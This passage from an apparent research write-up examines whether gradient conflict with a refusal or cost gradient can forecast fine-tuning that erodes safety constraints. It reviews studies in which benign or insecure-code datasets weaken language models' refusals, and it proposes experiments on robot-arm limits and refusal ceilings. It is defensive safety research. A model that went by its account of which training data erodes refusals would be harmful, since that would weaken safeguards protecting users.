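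Gradient conflict could in principle distinguish these cases. Training a model to answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse works against refusal on that prompt. Whether the change also affects refusal on genuinely harmful prompts depends, to first order, on the inner product between the new gradient and the refusal gradient on those harmful prompts. An obvious next experiment would combine this inner product with the initial refusal rate.

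A related measurement by Wang and colleagues was less encouraging, because it barely separated a dataset that weakened refusals from a harmless control early in training. They compared the weight changes from different datasets after 25 updates, using one type of attention matrix. The changes from the dataset that weakened refusals had cosines of 0.14 and 0.30 with those from two openly harmful datasets, compared with 0.11 and 0.29 for the control.

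The contrast was somewhat clearer in the 5% of weights where the dangerous and harmless runs differed most, with cosines of 0.13 and 0.04 for one of the harmful datasets. But finding those weights required a matched harmless run, which an engineer wouldn't normally have. Comparing a run with a refusal gradient might also work better than comparing it with another run's weight changes.

### Measures taken after the damage

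Some measurements that relate well to lost safety require a model that has already finished fine-tuning. The Overlap Score from Springer and colleagues, for example, measures how far a model's weight change overlaps with the directions to which safety is most sensitive. It separates harmful from benign datasets in full fine-tuning but not with low-rank adapters. Once the trained model is available, though, anyone who has it can test its safety directly by asking it harmful questions. Researchers could test the score as a forecast by computing it after the first few percent of training and comparing it with refusals at the end.

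The highest AUC that Reddy and colleagues report has the same limitation. They studied models that gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects after learning to write insecure code. They compared the gradient of each insecure or secure code example with the gradients of the model's own harmful answers, and scored the example by their similarity. When an insecure example was paired with a secure one, the insecure example scored higher 87% of the time for a Mistral model and 60% of the time for a Qwen model. But they computed the gradients on models that had already been trained on the insecure code, and the harmful answers didn't exist before that training.

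Guo and colleagues propose that increased sensitivity in the last layers, rather than gradient conflict, explains the loss of refusals. After training on 100 benign examples, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They estimated this matrix from the gradients of fixed refusal answers, which are small when the model assigns those answers a probability near 1 and grow as that probability falls. The rise may therefore partly reflect the same loss of refusals that it is supposed to explain.

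Their experiment on the model's internal activations has a similar problem. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations after the last layer with those of the safer model, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after that layer, so this replacement would restore most of the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

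These findings are more compatible with the gradient-conflict explanation than Guo and colleagues suggest. When the refusal loss has high curvature, the cost gradient changes quickly, so a run that starts with little conflict can soon have a lot. Measuring the curvature before fine-tuning might show how long a conflict measurement stays reliable.

### Missing evidence from reinforcement learning

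None of the reinforcement-learning experiments described so far recorded conflict with an old cost and then checked whether the policy later exceeded that cost's limit. Coursey and colleagues did not measure gradients, and Wołczyk and colleagues' tasks had no cost limits. Single-task methods such as PCRPO and GradS change the update as soon as they detect a conflict, so their results don't show what would have happened without that change.

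The idea that conflict gives useful warning of a violation therefore rests on the first-order formula and on indirect evidence from language models.

### Predicting a violation in advance

Researchers could test forecasting on the sorting arm while it trains on the drawers with no protection for its old collision limit. At regular checkpoints, they would run the sorting task without training on it and measure the collision cost and its gradient. They would then forecast whether the policy will exceed the sorting limit within a fixed number of updates, say 100. They should choose this number before looking at the results and leave out checkpoints where the policy is already over the limit.

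Conflict alone can't answer the question, because it doesn't include the slack. Let $h$ be the horizon and $\bar d_t$ the average of the last few applied updates. The first-order forecast is

$$\hat J_C(t+h) = J_C^{\text{old}}(\theta_t) - h\, g_{\text{cost}}(\theta_t)^\top \bar d_t ,$$

and the engineer should expect a violation if this is above $\ell$. Suppose each update raises the cost by 0.2. The forecast rise over 100 updates is 20, which breaks a limit with a slack of 5 but not one with a slack of 50. The cosine could be the same in both cases.

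Conflict also has to beat simpler predictors. The table lists the main candidates.

| Predictor | Needed from the old task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with the applied update | Fresh cost gradient | Slack, and conflict that develops later |
| Slack | Measured cost | Whether the cost is rising |
| Slack and recent trend | Two cost measurements | A change in direction since the first |
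| KL distance from the old policy | Old states | Whether the new behaviour is safer or more dangerous |
| Parameter distance | Saved weights | Which weights affect the old cost |

The recent trend in the old cost is probably the hardest predictor to improve on. Running the old task to estimate $g_{\text{cost}}$ also measures the old cost, so an engineer who can compute fresh conflict needs no extra runs to get the trend. The gradient is worth computing only if it predicts constraint loss better than the trend does alone.

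When the old cost is accelerating, measured conflict can predict a violation that the cost's past trend misses. In the earlier two-parameter example with an old cost of $50x^2$, the cost at time $t$ is about $0.125t^4$. Suppose the limit is 1.4 and an engineer at time 1.5 wants to forecast the cost at time 2, using checkpoints 0.5 apart. The cost is 0.63, up from 0.125 at the previous checkpoint. Extending that trend gives 1.14, which is under the limit. The inner product gives the current rate of increase, 1.69 per unit of time, and therefore a forecast of 1.48, which correctly predicts a violation. If the engineer also assumes that the conflict will keep growing as it has since the previous checkpoint, the forecast rises to 1.77, which is closer to the true cost of about 2.0.

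Noise could remove this advantage, since a useful gradient estimate may take even more episodes than a precise measurement of the cost. Researchers should therefore give each predictor the same number of old-task episodes and use separate episodes to decide whether a violation occurred. If the same episodes were used for both, a run of unlucky ones could raise both the prediction and the outcome.

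### Held-out runs and false alarms

Researchers should fit any warning threshold on some training runs and test it on others. Splitting the checkpoints of one run between the two sets would make predictors look more accurate than they are, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same. A hundred checkpoints from each of 40 runs give 4,000 rows, but only the 40 runs are independent.

The held-out runs should also include learning rates, batch sizes and new tasks that don't appear in the first set. Learning rate and batch size strongly affect the share of conflicts, so a threshold that works at one setting may fail at another. Varying the initial slack would also help, because a method trained only on arms that start close to their limits could learn to predict a violation every time.

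Forty runs would be enough to find a strong predictor but not to rank predictors that perform similarly. If 20 runs break the limit and 20 don't, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.08. With 80 of each, the standard error is about 0.04. Testing every predictor on the same runs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because an unusual run affects them all.

AUC also doesn't show how often a warning would be wrong. Suppose a violation follows 5% of checkpoints, and the warning goes off at 90% of those checkpoints and 10% of the others. Then only about a third of the warnings are correct. That may be acceptable if the response is to run a few hundred more sorting episodes, but not if it is to stop training. The researchers should also report how early the correct warnings come, since a warning one update before a violation is of little use.

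### Adding an intervention

To test whether removing conflict prevents erosion, researchers would add more runs and assign each at random to one of four treatments:

- training on the drawers with no protection
- projecting the optimizer's output against a fresh $g_{\text{cost}}$ whenever the two conflict
- turning each such update by the same angle in a random direction
- using a tuned Lagrange multiplier with the same old-task data

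The random turn controls for the disturbance that projection causes. If it preserves the limit as well as projection does, removing the conflict isn't what helped. Comparing projection with the multiplier shows whether projection is better than an ordinary way of using the same data.

Researchers should compare the treatments at the same level of drawer reward, not only after the same number of updates, because a method that barely learns to open drawers will usually preserve the sorting behaviour. They should also measure how much conflict remains on fresh episodes. If much remains, the experiment hasn't yet tested what happens when training removes the conflict.

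The forecasting results should come only from the unprotected runs. In a projected run, a high conflict reading triggers a correction that may prevent the predicted violation, so including those runs would understate how well conflict predicts violations.

Starting with a language model would take fewer resources. Researchers could set a ceiling on the attack success rate, fine-tune on datasets with different mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, and compute the refusal gradient from a fixed set of prompts. They could also include Wang and colleagues' initial refusal rate as a predictor with very little extra work. The prompts used to test whether the model exceeds the ceiling should be different from those used to compute the gradient.

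Constraint loss also has to be measured carefully. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but their average harmfulness was only 2.47 out of 5. In other runs, harmful answers became common early and then mostly disappeared with more training. Researchers should therefore record the refusal loss, the ASR and a harmfulness rating at every checkpoint, and decide beforehand whether a temporary violation counts as constraint loss.
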